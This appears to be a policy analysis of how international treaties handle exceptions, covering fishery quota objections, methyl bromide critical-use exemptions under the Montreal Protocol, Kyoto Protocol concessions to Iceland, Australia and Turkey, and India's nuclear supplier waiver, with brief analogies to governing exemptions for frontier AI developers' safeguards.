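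Even a 45-day review can be slow. By the panel's hearing on 26 June 2023, the fleets had caught about 67% of the year's limit for the whole stock. In the *Whaling in the Antarctic* case, Japan killed several hundred more whales between Australia's application and the judgment. The South Pacific procedure allows objectors to depart from a quota before the review. If a frontier developer lowered its safeguards in the same way, people could download the model long before a panel reported.

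### How much the rules explain

In the South Pacific, three reviews in ten years led to small adjustments and no seizures at sea, while the catch limit for the whole stock rose from 438,000 to 1,080,000 tonnes. The objection procedure probably contributed little to this recovery, because the steepest cuts came before the convention took effect, when limits were still voluntary. For 2011, the participants agreed to hold catches to 60% of the previous year's. Cuba, the Faroe Islands, South Korea and Venezuela said they could not accept this, and China offered a cut of 30% instead of 40%. These refusals did not spread. The stock failed to improve, and for 2012 every participant affirmed a limit of 40% of the 2010 catch, apparently because they feared having no fish left.

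A growing stock also makes review easier to accept. Russia could lose half of its claim in 2023 and still have a quota 15% larger than the year before. In the Northwest Atlantic in 1995, Greenland halibut was scarce and other stocks had collapsed, so every tonne one fleet gained meant a tonne less for another. A panel might not have prevented that conflict. The 2013 case is better evidence for the South Pacific's design, because Russia accepted a strict condition when the stock was close to its worst. But Russia had started with nothing, so it could only gain.

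Outside pressure explains much of the whaling record. Japan and Norway had the same right to object to the moratorium in 1982, but Japan gave up its objection because it stood to lose valuable fishing grounds. The United States also threatened Norway with trade sanctions in the 1990s but never imposed them, and Norway kept whaling. Minke whales are numerous in the Northeast Atlantic, so Norway's exemption has weakened the moratorium as a rule far more than it has endangered the species.

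Review covers only the states and waters subject to a limit. Peru never agreed to apply the jack mackerel limits in its own waters, as was its right, so it does not need to object to them there, and no panel can examine its reasons. Every year from 2019 to 2022, the total catch exceeded the recommended limit for the whole stock, although the catch in the area where limits were binding stayed below the binding limit. Some members blamed Peru. In 2022 the excess was 59,028 tonnes, about 45 times the tonnage Russia gained from the 2023 panel.

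## Treaty records: exceptions the other parties must grant

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a country that wants to keep using a banned pesticide must ask the other parties and obey the ban until they agree. The best-documented example is methyl bromide, a toxic gas used to disinfect soil before planting and to kill insects in mills and warehouses. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 1 January 2005. The parties granted one another exemptions totalling 16,050 tonnes for that year. The last exemption, for 2025, covered 2.85 tonnes.

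### What makes a use critical

The parties agreed the criteria in 1997, long before the ban took effect. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, a country can have methyl bromide for a "critical" use only if:

1. going without it would cause a significant market disruption;
2. users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits their crops and circumstances;
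3. they have taken all feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions;
4. existing stocks cannot supply enough gas of sufficient quality;
5. somebody is making an appropriate effort to test alternatives and get them approved, which for a developed country means showing that it has research programmes in place.

The applicant country alone decides whether it meets the first criterion. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which advises the parties, reviews the other four through a committee on methyl bromide.

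TEAP's *Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2004) states the committee's assumption that an alternative that had worked in one region would work in another, unless there was an obvious obstacle such as a very different climate. One grower's success therefore counted against other growers' claims, the reverse of how a competitor clause works. An AI regulator could similarly presume that a safeguard one developer already runs is feasible for the others.

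The committee also accepted some obstacles that the applicants' own governments had created. If a country had not approved an alternative fumigant, or required a wider buffer zone around fields treated with it, that could justify an exemption. As a result, similar uses in two countries sometimes got different answers.

### A request for cocoa beans

American users apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which invites applications every year. If the government supports a request, it nominates the use to the other parties. For example, the U.S. government's *Methyl Bromide Critical Use Nomination for Post Harvest Use by NPMA* (2005) covered buildings and goods treated by members of a pest control association. The State Department was the contact for that nomination.

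The United States asked for 61.519 tonnes for use on cocoa beans in 2006. TEAP's committee recommended 46.139, exactly a quarter less, probably because cutting a quarter each year would complete a transition in four years. The U.S. government's *Reply to MBTOC 2005* asked for the research behind the cut, including evidence that a four-year transition was affordable, and continued to request the missing 15.38 tonnes.

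The applicant bore the burden of proof, but the committee also had to justify its refusals. According to TEAP's *Evaluations of 2006 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2006), the committee had to cite studies whenever it proposed a cut and show where alternatives were feasible in similar circumstances. Members closely involved in a nomination did not take part in its detailed review, which mattered because 7 of the committee's 38 members were American. In 2006 the committee reached consensus on 86 of 90 nominations. The other four were all American, and four members wrote a minority report because they disagreed about how fast users could adopt alternatives.

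The parties make the final decision. At their meeting in Prague in November 2004, they allowed the United States 6,897.68 tonnes for all its uses in 2006, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2004). TEAP had recommended exactly this total, so cocoa probably got its 46.139 tonnes at that stage. But the parties met twice more in 2005 and raised the American total to 8,082 tonnes. An applicant could still get a larger exemption by returning with more arguments or further requests.

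The EPA then had to turn the parties' decision into a rule for American companies. According to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, the whole process could take up to three years. An AI developer would find that far too slow, but the ban stayed in force in the meantime, and growers knew its date years ahead.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* offers a faster route for emergencies: a country can use up to 20 tonnes after only notifying the secretariat. TEAP and the secretariat then judge the use by the ordinary criteria. The country itself decides whether it faces an emergency, but the limit restricts how much it can use if it decides wrongly.

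### Twenty-one years of exemptions

The figures below, in tonnes, come from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). Developing countries had until 2015 to end their use of methyl bromide, so their exemptions start that year.

| Year | Developed countries: nominated | Developed countries: approved | United States: approved | Developing countries: nominated | Developing countries: approved |
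|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 | – | – |
| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | 8,082 | – | – |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 6,749 | – | – |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 | – | – |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 4,262 | – | – |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,867 | 3,235 | – | – |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 | – | – |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 994 | – | – |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 562 | – | – |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 | – | – |
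| 2015 | 412 | 412 | 377 | 505 | 333 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 235 | 494 | 388 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 | 303 | 255 |
| 2018 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 264 | 210 |
| 2019 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 113 | 82 |
| 2020 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 77 | 55 |
| 2021 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 55 | 36 |
| 2022 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2023 | 20 | 34 | 0 | 20 | 19 |
| 2024 | 18 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| 2025 | 3 | 3 | 0 | – | – |

TEAP's nomination and approval entries for Australia do not match for 2023 and 2024, so the developed countries' nominated totals for those years are doubtful.

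TEAP usually recommended granting part of what countries requested. In its 2004 review, as corrected, it recommended 11,745 tonnes for 2006 and rejected 3,118 tonnes, about a fifth of what countries had requested by then. Twenty years later, it recommended all 2.85 tonnes that Canada requested.

#### Why they shrank

Refusals explain only part of the decline. Until 2013, the parties approved between 80% and 96% of what developed countries nominated each year, while nominations fell by 96%.

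However, the cuts had a lasting effect, because the committee generally used a country's last exemption as the benchmark for its next request. If countries had asked each year for the amount approved the year before, and the parties had cut every request by 15%, the total would have fallen to 27% of its 2005 level by 2013 (0.85^8). It fell to under 4%. Countries mostly asked for less than they had received the year before, presumably because alternatives were improving and they expected the committee to ask why they were not using them.

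The duty to research alternatives had little force at first. TEAP wrote in 2004 that many countries' plans to identify alternatives were limited or absent, and that it had not refused anyone for this reason. That year the parties required any country seeking exemptions after 2005 to submit, by February 2006, a national strategy for ending them. The strategy had to aim to avoid any increase except in unforeseen circumstances. The parties also required annual accounts of how much gas each applicant had acquired, used and kept in stock.

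Annual renewal can also become routine, as it did with the launch waivers for the shuttle's O-rings. Canada's exemption was 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020, and Australia's stayed between 28.98 and 29.79 tonnes for nine years. Canada's methyl bromide went to a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, where the provincial government would not accept the alternatives because of concerns about groundwater. Canada's requests began to fall steadily only after 2020. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which granted the last 2.85 tonnes, records Canada's commitment not to request an exemption for 2026. Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) reports that Canada's pesticide regulator also cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting.

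### Three criticisms of the methyl bromide exemptions

The early exemptions were very large, totaling 16,050 tonnes for 2005, of which the United States received about 60%. PAN North America, a group that campaigns against pesticides, had warned that allowing economic arguments would lead to increased use, and it considered the 2005 total to have justified the warning. It was right about the early years, but the American exemption ended after 2016 under the same criteria, so allowing economic arguments did not make the exemption permanent.

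The second criticism concerns stocks. Production is supposed to be allowed only when existing stocks cannot meet the need, yet American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the whole American exemption for 2005, and still held 9,974 tonnes in 2005. The United States reported just 443 tonnes on hand at the end of that year in its accounts to the parties, because those accounts covered only gas acquired under the exemption. TEAP points out that the stocks are privately owned and may not be made available to critical users, and that some reserve is normal in any trade. Even so, a stock that large is hard to reconcile with the fourth criterion.

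The table also overstates progress because of the stocks. A grower who stops applying for an exemption may have switched to another treatment or be using stockpiled gas. TEAP estimated in 2024 that about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stock remained.

The third and most serious criticism is that the Protocol does not limit methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which kills pests in goods that cross borders. No committee examines whether each use is necessary. According to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026), countries produced 8,935 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, more than the 2008 total for critical uses. The concentration of methyl bromide in the atmosphere had been falling but has levelled off.

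There are good reasons to treat quarantine differently. An invasive insect can do enormous damage, and importing countries often require exporters to use the treatment. But each government decides where quarantine ends and ordinary farming begins. The United States is the only party that classifies fumigating soil for nursery plants as quarantine. Other countries treated the same practice as a controlled use and phased it out through the critical-use process. As in trade, claimants preferred the exemption that was easier to get. American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes under the quarantine classification in 2009, equal to about a third of that year's American critical-use exemption.

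New Zealand reduced its quarantine use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, even though the Protocol set no limit. Stricter domestic rules on workers' exposure made the gas more expensive, and exporters began stripping bark from logs, using another fumigant and recapturing the gas they still needed. Some fumigation moved to India, but the reduction still suggests that many uses looked necessary only because nobody had questioned them.

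### More time for developing countries

The Protocol also treats one category of countries as a special case. Under Article 5, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the main ozone-depleting chemicals could delay its obligations by ten years. Countries had until 1999 to qualify.

A country claiming the delay did not have to prove hardship for each crop. Everybody knew which countries qualified and when the extra time would run out. But such a simple rule ignores later changes, so South Korea and Singapore still count as developing countries under the Protocol.

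By the 2015 deadline, developing countries had replaced 91.5% of their controlled use, largely through internationally funded projects that the Protocol's agencies carried out. Only four of them, Argentina, China, Mexico and South Africa, received critical-use exemptions afterwards. Together they got 333 tonnes in the first year, about 2% of what developed countries had received in their own first year. Developing countries had the advantage of adopting methods that others had spent a decade testing, but that is also a reason to give poorer parties a later date instead of a permanent exemption.

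### Three special circumstances in climate treaties

#### Iceland's smelters

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Iceland could emit 10% more than in 1990, but its economy was so small that one factory could use up the increase. An aluminium smelter producing 300,000 tonnes a year releases about 450,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the process itself, or roughly a fifth of Iceland's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

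At their meeting in Marrakesh in 2001, the climate parties agreed Decision 14/CP.7 on "single projects". A country could report a project's process emissions separately, and leave them out of its total where they would push it over its limit, if it met these conditions:

- The country had produced less than 0.05% of developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Iceland's share was under 0.02%.
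- The project added more than 5% to the country's own 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.
- It ran on renewable energy, which lowered emissions per unit of output, and used the best available technology.
- The exempted emissions averaged no more than 1.6 million tonnes a year, and nobody could trade them.

Iceland argued partly that its share of emissions was negligible and partly that a coal-powered smelter elsewhere would do more harm. Any developer could make similar claims about an AI model. But the decision limited both who could use the argument and how much they could emit, while California's AI law limits only who is exempt. Apart from Iceland, only microstates such as Monaco and Liechtenstein were below the eligibility ceiling, and they had no smelters. Germany could not have qualified by making the same argument.

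The exemption covered only 2008 to 2012. For the next period Iceland joined the European Union's shared target and could no longer use it.

#### Australia's land clearing

Australia already had a generous target, 108% of its 1990 emissions. In the last hours of the Kyoto talks, it also secured a sentence in Article 3.7 that let countries whose land use and forests were a net source of emissions in 1990 include emissions from changes in land use, such as clearing forest, in their 1990 figures. Australia had cleared much more land in 1990 than it had in the years since.

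Suppose a country emitted 400 units from energy, farming and industry in 1990 and 100 from land clearing. Its target is 108% of the 500 total, or 540. If clearing emissions have since fallen to 40, the other sources can grow by 25%, to 500, and the country still meets its target. Without the clause, those sources could have grown by only 8%.

The sentence does not name Australia, and any country in the same position could use it, but Australia gained by far the most. It sets no maximum or end date, and negotiators repeated it in the amendment that covered 2013 to 2020. Australia did not ratify the Protocol until 2007, so the concession did not secure its prompt participation.

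#### Turkey's unspecified difference

The 1992 UN climate convention listed Turkey among the rich countries because it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies. Turkey's income was far below that of most other members, but the listing would have obliged it to help pay for poorer countries' climate policies, and it refused to join the convention. In 2001 the parties removed Turkey from the list of donors and invited one another to recognise its "special circumstances", which set it apart from other developed countries. Turkey joined the convention in 2004 and the Kyoto Protocol in 2009, without a limit on its emissions. By 2020 its emissions were more than double their 1990 level.

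Turkey had a reasonable case, but the parties did not say what its special circumstances were. They set no income level or date, so nobody could tell when the circumstances would no longer apply. The parties reaffirmed them at later meetings, mostly in disputes over Turkey's access to climate finance.

### India's nuclear waiver

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear fuel and technology, is a harder test of collective approval. The group formed after India used technology acquired for peaceful purposes to test a nuclear device in 1974. In 1992 its members agreed to supply a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if international inspectors could monitor all its nuclear facilities. India would not open its military nuclear facilities to inspectors.

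In September 2008, after strong American pressure, all 45 members agreed to exempt India from this condition. India had promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, give inspectors wider powers, keep its moratorium on nuclear tests, and not spread the technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. India has largely kept these promises. The wider inspection powers took effect in 2014, and it has not tested a weapon since 1998.

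The waiver had no expiry date and no limit on how much members could sell. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested another weapon, but the final text provided only for consultation. Critics argued that imported fuel for civilian reactors would leave India more of its own uranium for weapons.

#### Did it encourage China's sales to Pakistan?

Pakistan, India's rival, also has nuclear weapons and keeps some facilities closed to inspectors. It wanted the same waiver, but the group did not grant it one. In October 2008, a month after the decision on India, Pakistan's foreign minister announced that China would build two more reactors at Chashma, where China had already built one and was finishing another. China later agreed to build two much larger reactors near Karachi, which started up in 2021 and 2022.

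China, a member of the group, had joined the consensus on India. Rather than ask for a waiver for Pakistan, it said the rule did not apply to the new Chashma reactors because they fell under an agreement from before China joined in 2004. The United States and others disputed this, but a group that decides by consensus could hardly condemn one of its own members.

The timing and Pakistan's demands for equal treatment suggest a connection between India's 2008 exemption and China's sale of reactors to Pakistan. Governments that had just exempted a friendly country were also in a weak position to object when China supplied a friend of its own. But China had been Pakistan's nuclear supplier since long before 2008, had strategic and commercial reasons to continue, and did not rely on the Indian precedent in its official defence. It might well have sold the reactors without the exemption.

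The waiver probably made China's sales harder to oppose without being the main reason for them. Other countries could also cite it to seek exceptions of their own. When India applied to join the group in 2016, Pakistan applied within days, and China insisted on criteria for all countries outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The 2008 decision contained India's promises but, unlike Iceland's exemption, no general test that another country could pass or fail.

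### Which exceptions ended

| Exception | Limit on its size | End date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Tonnes for each use | Every year, unless renewed | Fell to zero |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine uses | None | None | About 8,000 tonnes used in 2024 |
| Methyl bromide, developing countries' delay | A freeze, then a 20% cut | 2015 | Ended, with small exemptions afterwards |
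| Iceland's single projects | 1.6 million tonnes a year on average | 2012 | Ended |
| Australia's land clearing | None | None | Repeated for the next period |
| Turkey's special circumstances | None | None | Reaffirmed several times |
| India's nuclear waiver | None | None | Still in force |

The other parties approved all seven exceptions at the outset, so approval alone cannot explain why three ended and four did not. The three that ended each had a size limit and an end date. Of these, only the critical-use exemptions also required evidence for each renewal, and only they shrank step by step.

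Seven exceptions from three sets of agreements are far too few for a statistical test. Negotiators may also put dates on exceptions they expect to become unnecessary and leave them off those that powerful countries insist on keeping. In that case, the date would be a sign of weak demand for the exception and would have little effect of its own.

The two methyl bromide exemptions make the fairest comparison because they concern the same gas under the same treaty in the same years. Quarantine officials may still have had fewer substitutes than strawberry growers, but that does not explain why American nursery soil kept its exemption under the quarantine label after other countries had stopped fumigating theirs.
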